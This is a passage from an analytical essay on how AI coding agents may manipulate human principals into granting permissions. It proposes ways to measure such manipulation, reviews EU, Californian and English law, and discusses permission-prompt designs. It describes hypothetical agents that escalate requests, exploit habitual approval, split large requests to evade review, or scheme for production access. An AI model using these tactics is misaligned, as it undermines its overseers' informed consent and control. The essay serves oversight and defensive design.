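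A persuasive baseline causes the opposite problem, making distortion look smaller than it is. The cards in Google DeepMind's health experiments took the form of focus group reviews and worked unusually well, which may partly explain why the model seemed less effective on health. The same could happen with permissions. If approval is 60% after the series and 50% after a neutral summary, distortion is 10 points. If a slightly promotional summary raises approval to 58%, distortion appears to be 2 points, even though the series affected people just as much.

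For this reason, the agent's developer shouldn't write the summary alone. Researchers could ask two people who don't know the expected result to write versions independently, then give each version to half the group. If approval rates differ between the versions, the researchers can report a range for the distortion.

### Effects that take months

An afternoon in a laboratory poorly reproduces the conditions of working with a coding agent for six months. Participants know they are being studied, and their mistakes won't harm real customers. The interval between requests may also matter. Freedman and Fraser waited three days between their telephone calls, and in an experiment by Schwarzwald, Bizman and Raz (1983), a petition raised donations two weeks later, but neither result shows what happens after hundreds of prompts.

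A company could study slower effects during ordinary work by using a second reader. Whenever an agent asks for production access, the principal decides as usual, but the software holds the deployment until a colleague who hasn't seen the earlier requests reads a neutral summary and decides separately. The table gives invented results for 200 requests.

| | Colleague approves | Colleague refuses |
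|---|---|---|
| **Principal approves** | 96 | 28 |
| **Principal refuses** | 8 | 68 |

The principals approved 124 requests, or 62%, and the colleagues approved 104, or 52%. The estimated distortion is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The margin would be about 10 points if the principals and colleagues had judged separate groups of 200 requests, because the requests would vary between the groups. It would also be wider than 6 points if the 200 requests came from only a few principals. The table also shows that the 10 points are a net figure, made up of 28 approvals that a fresh reader wouldn't have given and 8 refusals that a fresh reader would have reversed.

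This method assumes the colleague has the same information as the principal. A principal who has worked with the agent for months may know things the summary leaves out, such as why an apparently failed rehearsal doesn't matter. The company could ask the principal and the colleague to explain each disagreement, and correct the summary where necessary. It would also have to vary whether the agent makes its requests in a growing series, since a disagreement could otherwise come from fatigue caused by other work.

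The company could also plant some requests that ought to be refused, and block the action if the principal approves it. If principals caught 80% of the planted requests in their first month and 50% in their sixth, their checking would have got worse. The company would have to keep the planted requests equally hard to catch and count principals who stopped using the agent, because the most cautious people may be the first to leave. It would also have to keep the agent the same. A product like Cursor's Composer can change every five hours, so the way it asks for permission could change significantly during a six-month study.

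## What laws and developers' rules test for, and which decision each test serves

Legislators and judges use rougher versions of the intent and effect tests because they can't run an experiment on 1,200 engineers before they settle a question. Most of their rules protect shoppers, website users and people who sign over their homes. Few were written for coding agents, but they show how each test works when a decision depends on the result.

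### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

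"Purposefully" points towards the intent test and "effect" towards the effect test. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discussed a draft with nearly the same wording and treated "purposefully" as significant. They proposed looking for an incentive to influence people, an intention to do so, and covertness. Their conditions for intention were much like Ashton's, so agent C would not fall under the ban unless its behaviour showed some kind of planning.

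The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* take a broader view, in which a developer's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient for the ban but not necessary. The ban can cover a system that, much like agent C, learned manipulative techniques because they earned approval in training, even if no human wanted this. The objective can also be an implicit one of the system's own, so the developers of agents A and B couldn't defend themselves by saying the plan wasn't theirs.

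The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the developer took appropriate preventive measures. The first condition resembles Klenk's requirement that manipulation not be accidental, and the second tests whether the developer was careful. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

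Permission requests could fall under the ban, but the harm threshold excludes most of them. If agent C's deployment breaks a shop's checkout page for an hour, the harm probably isn't significant. If the deployment destroys the only copy of a clinic's patient records, the harm may well be significant. The person harmed need not be the one who made the decision, so harm to the patients counts even though an engineer gave the approval. It is less certain that a loss to the company alone would count, because the Act refers to harm to persons and the Commission's examples concern people. The Commission also wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, since it carries the Act's highest fines.

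The ban covers the sale and use of a system, and the distortion only has to be likely, so it helps Agent B's developer little that one principal happened to read the log. The European Commission judges what is likely using consumer law's "average" person, who is reasonably well informed and observant. Authorities may look at particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to them. Outside causes that a developer couldn't foresee or control don't count. A principal's sleepless night would be such a cause, but a developer whose agent sends 50 prompts a day can foresee that people will stop reading them.

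An agent that openly asks for access every hour can also fall under the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban covers techniques whose effect people can't resist even when they are aware of them.

The Act covers significant harm that accumulates over time, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that it will prevent harm that builds up through seemingly insignificant conversations. He writes about therapy chatbots, but most requests in an escalation of permissions also look trivial on their own. Franklin and colleagues raise the related problem that a system can change someone's preferences now and their behaviour much later. Both problems seem smaller for permissions than for therapy, because an escalation ends in a decision about a specific permission, and an investigator can work backwards from that decision.

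### Dark patterns in California

A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a cookie banner with a large "Accept" button and no way to decline. California's consumer privacy law defines it as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", decision-making or choice. *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), the California Privacy Protection Agency's advisory for businesses, says that dark patterns "are about effect, not intent."

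The regulations are slightly less absolute. In the version that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) now applies, a business's intent is a factor but isn't decisive. An interface is still a dark pattern if the business didn't intend its effect but knows about it and leaves the interface unchanged. The previous version, which appears in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, said only that such an interface "may still be" one. It also counted deliberate ignorance against a business, which the current version doesn't mention. Under the current version, agent C's developers could no longer use the excuse that nobody meant any harm once they had seen figures showing distortion, but they would face less risk if they never collected the figures.

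An agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern isn't consent, so the business is in the same position as if it had never asked. The effect test suits this consequence because no one has to prove bad faith to cancel the agreement, and punishment can be decided later.

The law covers consumers' choices about their personal information, so it wouldn't apply to an engineer who approves a deployment. It might apply to a shopping assistant that gets a customer to let its owner sell her location history. Several of the regulations' examples would also be useful to anyone designing permission prompts:

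- A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" is unequal, because the person can't refuse.
- A false countdown is misleading.
- A business shouldn't offer "Yes" and then "No" several times and reverse the order for a question where the person would expect otherwise.
- Silence isn't consent.

The reversed buttons exploit a habit that people formed by answering harmless questions, much as agent A's last request did. The rule about silence would have prohibited what the agent did in the Hugging Face incident, when it gave others 40 seconds to object.

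### Undue influence and the burden of proof

English courts can cancel a gift or contract that one person obtained through undue influence over another, for example by abusing their trust. Few people witness such influence, so the courts sometimes presume it. According to *First thoughts on RBS v Etridge* (Mitchell, 2001), a lawyer's early reading of the leading judgment, the person who wants to cancel the transaction has to show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction "calls for explanation" because its nature and circumstances suggest that influence brought it about. The other party then has to disprove undue influence.

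The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) decided a group of appeals, most of them about wives who had mortgaged the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client, the courts assume that one party trusted the other. PastPaperHero's *Royal Bank of Scotland Plc v Etridge*, a case note for students, explains that the stronger party can rebut the presumption of undue influence by showing that the other acted freely and with full understanding, usually after independent legal advice.

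The rule covers only transactions that need an explanation, so it doesn't apply to every favour between people who trust each other. A client's gift of her house to her solicitor needs an explanation, but a box of chocolates doesn't. By analogy, permission to read the error logs would not need one, while permission to deploy to production probably would.

Lawyers disagree about whether undue influence concerns the stronger party's misconduct or the weaker party's impaired consent, much as intent and effect tests differ. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), the Court of Appeal cancelled gifts of nearly £300,000 from an elderly man to a neighbour who had looked after him. It held that the presumption of undue influence would apply even if she had done nothing wrong. The presumption lets a court deal with such a case without first deciding what the stronger party intended.

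There is a good case for putting a similar burden on an agent that gains authority from its own principal. The principal relies on the agent's account of its work, and the agent has the full record, so the agent can show that the rehearsals passed more easily than the principal can discover that they failed. Courts presume influence between solicitor and client even though the client can dismiss the solicitor, because the danger comes from the client's reliance on the solicitor's judgment. The same reasoning would apply to a principal who can switch the agent off.

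Patricia Greenspan's *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003) supports treating agents more strictly than salespeople. She argues that what is wrong with manipulation depends on the terms of the relationship between the two parties. Buyers don't expect a car dealer to mention a rival's better offer, so the dealer's silence breaks no terms. An agent works for its principal, who can reasonably expect to hear about a failed rehearsal. The terms can also differ between agents. A monitoring agent whose job is to wake an engineer during an outage can send the same alert every five minutes without breaking the terms, but a coding agent that does this to get production access breaks them. A company can reduce doubt about the terms by writing them down.

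Greenspan's view is less helpful when the terms themselves are bad. If a company tells its agents to press for approval until someone gives in, an agent that does so breaks no terms with the company, but it impairs the engineer's judgment as much as it would if the company had forbidden the pressure.

The burden would work differently for software in two ways. First, the agent should have to meet it before the permission takes effect, because no court can undo a leak of customer data the way it can order someone to return a house. Second, the evidence should be something the agent doesn't write, such as automatic test results or a colleague's review, because an agent that is good at winning approval will probably also be good at arguing that it deserved it. This evidence would serve the same purpose as the independent advice.

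English law also gives duties to banks, even though they usually haven't influenced anyone. When the circumstances suggest a risk of undue influence, the bank must take reasonable steps to check that the person understands what they are agreeing to. The courts are still working out when this duty applies. Hill updated his review of the cases, *Undue Influence* (2025), after the Supreme Court decided *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* that June. The court held that the duty can apply to a couple's joint loan even if only part of it pays off one partner's debts, as long as that part is more than trivial. The company that makes the permission software is in a position rather like the bank's, and it could require a separate check whenever a mostly routine request includes one permission that isn't routine.

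### What developers' rules look for

AI companies also write rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

The warning sign resembles Dowding and Oprea's hypothetical disclosure test, except that the model applies it to itself. It should stop agent A, which couldn't comfortably explain why it started with the error logs. It won't stop agent C, which has no plan to disclose, and it does little to stop an agent that has convinced itself that approvals users gave without reading the requests are a good record. The ban on exploiting weaknesses is broader, because it covers agent C, which exploits a weakness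 even without a plan. But a model can follow the ban only if it recognises what it is doing, so for agent C the ban is more useful to developers deciding what to reward.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. This is mostly an intent test because it depends on the assistant having an agenda, and agent B fails it. The September 2025 version also limits an agent to goals that follow from its instructions, and requires an agreed scope for autonomous work, including a point at which the agent must stop until someone renews its authority. Whether an agent has broken these limits does not depend on its intent, so they are easier to enforce than a ban on hidden agendas.

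Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which helps the company decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. A model might therefore reach it without ever having manipulated anyone. Agent C could also distort approvals at a thousand companies without coming near it, so the threshold can't be used to determine whether a particular request was manipulative.

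### Three decisions about agents B and C

A company that discovers what agents B and C have been doing must decide whether the approvals they obtained should stand, what to do with the agents, and whom to hold responsible. These decisions depend on different facts.

| Decision | What it depends on | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the approval stand? | Whether the principal weighed the evidence | Yes, because the principal read the log | No, someone should review the request afresh |
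| Should the developer retrain or withdraw the agent? | What the agent tends to do with other principals | Withdraw it, then find out what else it plans | Change the reward and retrain it |
| Who is to blame? | What the people involved intended or neglected | Whoever gave it the plan or ignored signs of one | The developers, if they knew or should have known |

Suppose agent B's principal read the log and made a sound decision to approve the deployment. Their consent was valid. If the company later finds evidence of the plan, the approval is still sound, but the company has good reason to trust the agent less. It can leave the finished deployment in place and still withdraw the agent's permission to make another.

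Agent C's approval was faulty from the start because nobody weighed the evidence, but the deployment was not necessarily a mistake. A colleague who reads the log might decide that it contains enough evidence to approve the deployment, and the company could then replace the faulty approval with a valid one.

The decision about the agents depends on what they tend to do across many principals and situations. Agent B will probably try again with an engineer who has less time, and agent C will send its series to everyone. Changing the reward, as Cursor did, has a good chance of working on agent C. Agent B may switch tactics instead, so its developers would have to check for that.

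Responsibility depends on people's intentions and care. Agent C's developers are to blame if they knew what their reward favoured and kept using it. If they tested for the problem and missed it, they at least took the kind of preventive measures the European Commission looks for. Agent B's plan may have come from its developers, from a user who told it to get access by any means, or from neither. The principal who approved agent C's request without opening the log shares some responsibility, though less if the company sent them 50 prompts that day.

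The decisions also need different amounts of evidence. Acting on a suspicion is worthwhile when its probability is higher than

cost of acting ÷ loss prevented if the suspicion is right.

Suppose a fresh review takes $50 of a colleague's time and would prevent a $5,000 loss if the approval was bad. The company should order one if the chance of a bad approval is above 1%. This is the most urgent decision, and it depends least on intent, which is hard to prove. Withdrawing the agent might cost $20,000 and prevent a $60,000 loss if the agent is scheming, so the chance of scheming must be above one in three to justify it. Accusing a developer of manipulation requires more certainty than either, because a false accusation harms someone who did nothing wrong. A 40% chance that an agent is scheming is therefore enough to withdraw it but far too low to blame anyone.

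### Requests that depend less on either test

A company can also change how agents ask, so that a plan or a bad habit has less to work with.

Many agents reach email, files and other tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Software that uses MCP often lets the user allow a tool once or always. Someone who always allows a search tool so that the agent can find a price list also allows it to search their private files. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in the sales folder. ConLeash describes each action by what goes in, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action does. It lets actions go ahead within limits the user has already approved and asks the user again about anything outside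 them. Users can also set rules that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to strangers.

On 984 recorded sequences of actions, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's limits. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 actions that exceeded limits. Asking about all 1,435 actions in those sessions would have meant about 29 prompts per session, compared with about six for asking only about actions that exceeded a limit. In a study with 16 users, participants chose narrow standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose broad ones under the ordinary system, and 15 preferred ConLeash.

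The user study shows what people liked and chose, but not whether they judged requests better. Li and colleagues also intend the limits to widen gradually as trust grows, but ConLeash cannot distinguish trust the agent has earned from earlier approvals it engineered. If a tired user widens the limit five times, ConLeash will enforce the fifth version. Its main protection against a scheming agent is that it writes the options itself, so the agent can't word them to its own advantage.

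If approvals expire after a month, a bad one does damage for a month at most, but the principal gets more prompts. An agent with 12 standing permissions would need 144 renewals a year if each lasted a month, or 48 if each lasted three. Renewals are also easy to approve out of habit, since the principal has agreed to the same thing before. It would help to let unused permissions lapse without a prompt, and to show in each renewal request what the agent did with the permission since the last one, including anything that went wrong.

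For large requests, a colleague who hasn't seen the earlier ones can do a fresh review from a neutral summary. In the invented example of 200 production requests, the colleague refused 28 that the principal had approved. If each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours in total, or about 1.8 hours for each approval stopped. That is worth the time if a bad deployment takes a team two days to repair, but not if someone can reverse it in a minute. The colleague will get tired if every request counts as large, so the company should reserve the review for permissions whose effects are serious or hard to undo.

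An agent could avoid the review by splitting one large request into ten small ones. It might do this deliberately, like agent B, or because small requests earned more approvals in training, like agent C. Whether a request is reviewed should therefore depend on the total authority the agent would have if the request were approved. Permission to read customer records and permission to send email may each look modest, but together they let the agent send those records to anyone.

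**Plain prompts.** The remaining changes take very little effort. A prompt can show "Allow" and "Refuse" buttons of the same size, always in the same order, and treat silence as a refusal. It can present a one-off action separately from the standing rule the agent requests with it. After a refusal, the software can block further requests for the same permission until the agent has new evidence, which would deal with the agent that asks every hour. A general warning that the agent may be trying to influence the principal is probably a poor substitute, since Krook cites evidence that labelling AI systems can make people trust them more.
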